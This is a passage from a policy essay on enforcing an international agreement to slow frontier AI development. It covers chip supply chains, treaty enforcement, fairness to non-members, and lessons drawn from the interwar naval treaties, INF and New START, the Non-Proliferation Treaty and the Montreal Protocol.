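Denying chips to countries outside the agreement also depends on suppliers that may be outside it. If the United States and China cut off South Korea's supply of finished chips, South Korea could retaliate by restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory. That would hurt the signatories even if they had stopped training new models, because they would still need chips to serve users. South Korea would probably have to be a founding member of the agreement and help write its terms.

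Taiwan presents a different difficulty, because inspectors would have to follow new AI chips from TSMC's factories. Under the draft, the body coordinating those inspections would answer to an Executive Council that included Beijing. Taiwan would see giving Beijing any authority over its most important industry as a threat, and Beijing would object to Taiwan signing as a state. American inspectors might be able to do the work under a separate arrangement, if Beijing trusted their reports.

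China would also have to withhold its own chips from other countries. It would lose few sales today, since Huawei has few chips to spare. It would lose more if Chinese production grew and countries cut off from American chips offered to buy Chinese ones.

If denial failed, Scher and colleagues would have members try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first, except in an emergency. As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls protective actions, such as sabotaging a project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. They could not use such an attack to take territory or change a government, and they would have to explain publicly what would make them stop. A member could act without waiting for approval from the council, which would review the attack afterwards.

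Barnett expects that leaders who fear AI enough to restrain their own companies will also be willing to enforce the rules on other countries. That is plausible for sanctions against a weak country, but less so for an attack on an ally or on a nuclear power such as India, Britain, France or Russia. South Korean leaders would not easily believe an American threat to bomb one of their data centres, and China would run an enormous risk if it bombed one itself. Sanctions on the Netherlands could disrupt the supply of machines that the enforcement system depends on.

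Threats are most believable against a country that hosts large data centres but lacks a nuclear deterrent or a committed protector. They would therefore put more pressure on some Gulf or South-East Asian hosts than on South Korea, even though South Korea is more capable of overtaking the signatories. The legal case is also weak, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not one. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other's attacks, but a country that never signed would not be bound by that promise.

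### Is it fair to ask other countries to stay behind?

Beijing fears that a freeze would preserve America's lead, and South Korea or India could object that it would preserve the lead of both superpowers. Under the strictest proposal, no member could train a new model with more than about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI is estimated to have used for GPT-4, but the United States and China could keep using much larger models they had already trained.

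Members would also have unequal power. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus, while other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Inspections could also differ, with foreign inspectors getting less access to council members' sensitive military sites. Although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might suffer if members thought this unfair, they want the council to stay small so that it can react quickly. Adding South Korea or the European Union to the council would make the agreement more legitimate, but the consensus rule would also give each a veto.

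An opinion article in The Brussels Times complains that Europe is left out even when others discuss pacing AI. It notes that the EU's AI Act already provides for model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds, and warns that Washington and Beijing may deal with AI incidents between themselves while each leads its own group of countries. The article says that Europe's rules have little effect without leverage, but it overlooks ASML. Although Europe has little influence as a developer of frontier models, it has a good deal because ASML supplies machines that every advanced chip factory needs.

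Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the race can harm countries that stay out of it. If an American or Chinese company lost control of a dangerous system, Kenya and Brazil could suffer despite having had no say in building it. A slowdown would protect them too, and most countries would give up little by agreeing not to train models they could not afford anyway. This argument is strong for countries without frontier ambitions but weaker for South Korea, which wants its own models because it fears that others will one day cut off its access to theirs.

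A fairer offer would have to address that fear. The signatories could guarantee access to their existing models, give suppliers and fast followers a vote, and agree to lift the limits under conditions that do not depend only on Washington and Beijing. Each concession would reduce the two leaders' remaining advantage. But Washington has already restricted foreign access to some of the most capable American models on security grounds, and Beijing was considering similar limits in July. If both continue in this direction, other governments will have more reason to build their own models before any agreement can stop them.

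## What happened to earlier arms agreements when outsiders kept building?

Outsiders made all four arrangements below harder to keep, but none collapsed because of outsiders alone. Almost every country eventually joined two of them.

| Agreement | Members | Outsiders | What outsiders did | How members responded | What the text provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Germany, the Soviet Union, and later Japan | Built warships | Made a separate deal with Germany, then raised their own limits | A conference, and from 1930 a right to build more |
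| INF Treaty and New START | US and Soviet Union, later Russia | China | Built missiles and warheads | The US cited China when it left the INF Treaty and when it discussed a successor to New START | Withdrawal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly all countries | India, Pakistan, Israel | Built nuclear weapons | Restricted nuclear exports, then exempted India | Inspections as a condition of nuclear trade |
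| Montreal Protocol | Mainly rich countries at first, eventually all | China and India until the early 1990s | Kept producing banned chemicals | Paid for cleaner technology | Limits on trade with non-members |

### Naval limits between the wars

In 1922, five powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Its rules on outsiders mainly restricted supplying them with warships. Members could not build a warship for a non-member that was larger than they could build for themselves, and could not sell or give their own warships to any foreign navy. A member that felt threatened by a change of circumstances could call a conference, but could not raise its own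 limit.

The 1930 London treaty added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted them. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty and remained free to build these smaller ships. Article 21, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, therefore let any of the three exceed its limits if it judged that new construction by an outsider had materially affected its security. The escalator clause, as it became known, required that country to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then expand in proportion.

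In July 1936, Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons, an increase of 27%. The United States "very reluctantly" did the same, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). A proportionate increase to Japan's destroyer limit of 105,500 tons would have been about 28,000 tons, but Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels* reports that Japan planned to keep only 11,059 tons of extra destroyers, along with 15,598 tons of submarines. The clause allowed members to match an increase only in the same category. Another report in Papers Past says American officials were therefore likely to treat Japan's step as a separate use of the clause, and that they expected Japan to blame Soviet submarines in the Pacific.

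That December, Britain considered using the clause again to keep five old cruisers. Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the navy, justified this to Parliament by citing "the deterioration of the general international situation", according to Hansard (1936). The clause, however, applied only in response to new ships built by an outsider. Reading it so loosely did little harm because the treaty was due to expire within weeks, but doing the same early in a long agreement could have made the limits meaningless.

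### German rearmament and Japan's departure

Germany was outside the Washington treaty, but the 1919 peace settlement limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. In 1929 it began building the *Deutschland*, which officially met that limit but carried much heavier guns than a cruiser. The ship helped set off a battleship race between France and Italy, two treaty members that were already rivals. France responded in 1932 with a battleship of 26,500 tons, Italy began two of 35,000 tons in 1934, and France began one of the same size a year later.

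In June 1935, Britain tried to limit German naval building with a separate agreement that let Germany build up to 35% of British tonnage. On the 1922 figures, that meant about 184,000 tons of battleships, slightly more than France was allowed. Britain had not consulted France, which saw the agreement as approval of German rearmament.

It also left Britain little room to satisfy Japan, which wanted a navy as large as the British or American one. The Washington ratio allowed Japan 60% of Britain's battleship tonnage. With Germany at 35%, the two together would have 95%, so Britain could just about match both. If Japan had won equality, their combined total would have been 135%.

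Germany was not the main reason Japan left the naval system. Japan gave notice in December 1934, six months before the Anglo-German agreement. Many of its naval officers had resented the ratio since 1922, and its army had occupied Manchuria in 1931. Under the Washington treaty, notice from one member ended the agreement for all, so the limits on total battleship tonnage expired at the end of 1936.

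Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in March 1936, which limited each battleship to 35,000 tons but did not limit the number of battleships. According to Time magazine, the three governments heard in early 1938 that Japan, now an outsider, was building battleships of 46,000 tons, and asked it whether this was true. Japan refused to reveal its plans, on the grounds that a country with a weaker navy could not do without secrecy, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. This is an early example of the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

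The three governments had to decide how to respond without proof that Japan was building such ships. France had been unable to confirm it and warned its partners about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. Cordell Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that an outsider had exceeded the limits, but argued that Japan's refusal to provide information was itself a threat to American security. On 30 June 1938 the three raised their limit to 45,000 tons, as Hansard (1938) records.

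Japan had exceeded the old limit, as reported, but by far more than the reports suggested. The *Yamato*, which Japan had begun in November 1937, displaced about 64,000 tons, so no one could have matched it even under the new limit.

Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the breakdown of naval limitation showed the vulnerability of an agreement that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The technical gaps had caused trouble from the start. The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed in cruisers instead. Hall also credits the treaty system with letting Britain hand naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction. The system did more to help relations between its two strongest members than to solve the problem of Japan or Germany.

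An AI agreement could borrow the escalator clause. If Washington and Beijing limited each training run to 100 units of computation and South Korea then trained a model with 130, both signatories could raise their limit to 130 and keep the inspections. Withdrawal would end both the limit and the inspections. But the clause would work only if the signatories could tell what South Korea had done. In 1938, three governments could not establish the size of the *Yamato*, a battleship more than 250 metres long, and software is much easier to hide. They also had more time, since the ship took four years to enter service. An AI version would need an agreed standard of evidence and a deadline of weeks, or each signatory could raise its limit whenever it was nervous.

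### The INF Treaty and New START

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. China never joined and went on to build a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

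In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly called on other countries to accept the same ban, but they offered no reward for joining or penalty for refusing. A member's only remedy against an outsider under the treaty was to withdraw, on six months' notice, if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The United States formally justified leaving the INF Treaty by accusing Russia of violating it. It had said since 2014 that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, and its NATO allies endorsed the accusation in December 2018. But when Trump announced the planned withdrawal in October 2018, he complained about both Russia and China. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The next day, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia, and on 18 August the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

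Russia's alleged violation was probably the more important cause, because the United States would have struggled to stay indefinitely in a two-member treaty that the other member was breaking. China's missiles made the treaty less worth saving, because even if Russia had returned to compliance, American forces in Asia would still have lacked a type of missile that China had in large numbers. But China did not force the United States out, since the treaty had always allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

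The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, is a clearer example of outsiders' influence. When the United States left it in 2002, President George W. Bush cited the danger of future "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke recounts. He did not need to accuse Russia of cheating. The outsiders' missiles were again only part of the case, because Bush also argued that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse.

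New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join talks on a successor, and American officials at a meeting in Vienna put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. China, which did not attend, said its arsenal was far smaller. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty in 2021 without China. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, alleging American non-compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

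China's arsenal, estimated at about 600 warheads in 2025, makes a new agreement difficult. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, no pair of limits could satisfy both governments while China had any warheads. With Russia at 1,550, the United States would want 2,150. Russia would then want 2,150 too, which would raise the American requirement to 2,750.

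Washington could escape this by deciding that it does not need to match both rivals, perhaps because a force that can survive an attack and retaliate is large enough. Britain once made a similar decision. Its rule had been to keep a navy as strong as the next two combined, but Hall writes that by 1909 the Admiralty realised it could not afford to build against both Germany and the United States.

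An AI agreement could face the same problem from the Chinese side. If China wanted as much compute as the United States and its partners combined, and the United States wanted at least as much as China, no pair of limits would satisfy both unless the partners had no compute. Limiting the partners' compute would reduce the problem. So would an agreement that made each side feel secure without equality. A nuclear force that can survive an attack can provide that kind of security, but there is no accepted AI equivalent.

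### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was mainly meant to stop new competitors from emerging. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promised not to acquire the bomb. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members could supply nuclear fuel and equipment to countries without the bomb only if international inspectors monitored their use.

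Coe and Vaynman argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers were acting together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The cooperation mattered because a country refused by one superpower might otherwise have turned to the other. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to a country and each superpower can impose a punishment that takes away 6. Building the bomb leaves the country 4 better off if only one superpower punishes it, but 2 worse off if both do. A reward worth 3 for staying without the bomb, such as reactors or military protection, gives the country even more reason not to build one.

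Washington and Moscow sometimes worked together to restrain outsiders. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, American intelligence confirmed the find, and both governments pressed South Africa, which called off its preparations. The pressure delayed a test but did not end the programme. South Africa went on to build six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

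In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries never wanted the bomb and others felt safe under American protection, but an agreement can be useful without stopping every outsider.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by jointly tightening their rules. In 2008 they exempted India from some of those rules, largely because the United States urged them to. India thus gained access to civilian nuclear trade 34 years after its test without giving up its weapons, which weakened one of the incentives for other countries to comply with the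 treaty.

North Korea, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and then withdrew in 2003. According to Finke, many members do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The treaty survived these cases partly because most members did not feel directly threatened by the outsiders. India's bomb mattered a great deal to Pakistan but not to Mexico. Members of an agreement to slow AI would have more reason to feel threatened by even one outsider if a single reckless developer of superintelligence anywhere could endanger everyone.

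The NPT also did little to slow the superpowers themselves. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and roughly 70,000 in 1986.

South Korea is a particularly useful comparison for AI. It had a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, and it ratified the NPT in 1975 under pressure from the United States, which could threaten to withhold military protection and help with nuclear power. The United States still has leverage over South Korea, but using it would hurt the United States more now than in 1975 because of South Korea's memory chips.

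Uranium is also easier to inspect than AI would be. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. No similar measurement separates a useful commercial model from a dangerous one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol dealt with a commercial technology. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. A country that refused to join could keep making CFCs while members paid for alternatives, and its factories could take over the markets that members had left.

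The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and some products containing them, from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these limits were crucial because they became more powerful as membership grew. Suppose joining costs a country $6 billion, and trade with each member is worth $1 billion to it. The country does better to stay out if the agreement has five members but to join if it has seven, and each new member increases the loss for countries still outside.

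Poorer countries also got more time and money. Those that used few CFCs per person could delay their first cuts by ten years. China and India wanted more, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and Finke reports that none has withdrawn.

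There were other reasons besides trade limits and money. The worst effects of ozone loss included skin cancer, so rich countries had a strong interest in cutting CFCs even if others did not. Chemical companies such as DuPont could also sell the substitutes. Barrett's argument better explains why outsiders joined than why the leading producers initially agreed to act.

This case offers the best model of the four for rewarding outsiders who join an AI slowdown. Limits on chip sales could work like the CFC trade ban. Money alone probably wouldn't persuade South Korea, which wants secure access to advanced AI. Guaranteed use of foreign models would be the nearest equivalent to a substitute chemical, but that access could be withdrawn more easily than a factory's switch to another chemical could be reversed.

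Members could also share safety techniques with outsiders. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Sharing ways to control AI would make outsiders safer but would not necessarily slow them down. If a technique also made models more useful, it could help outsiders catch up.

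The first ozone agreement, a 1985 convention, committed countries mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke thinks AI is moving too quickly for research to come before limits. He would set limits immediately and use the next five years to work out when to relax them.

Ozone negotiators also had the advantage that anyone could measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and emissions fell. The ozone layer could tolerate a delay of about six years, but in Gan's example of an AI pause, a country that cheated could catch up with the leader in 12 months, and air measurements would not detect its training runs.
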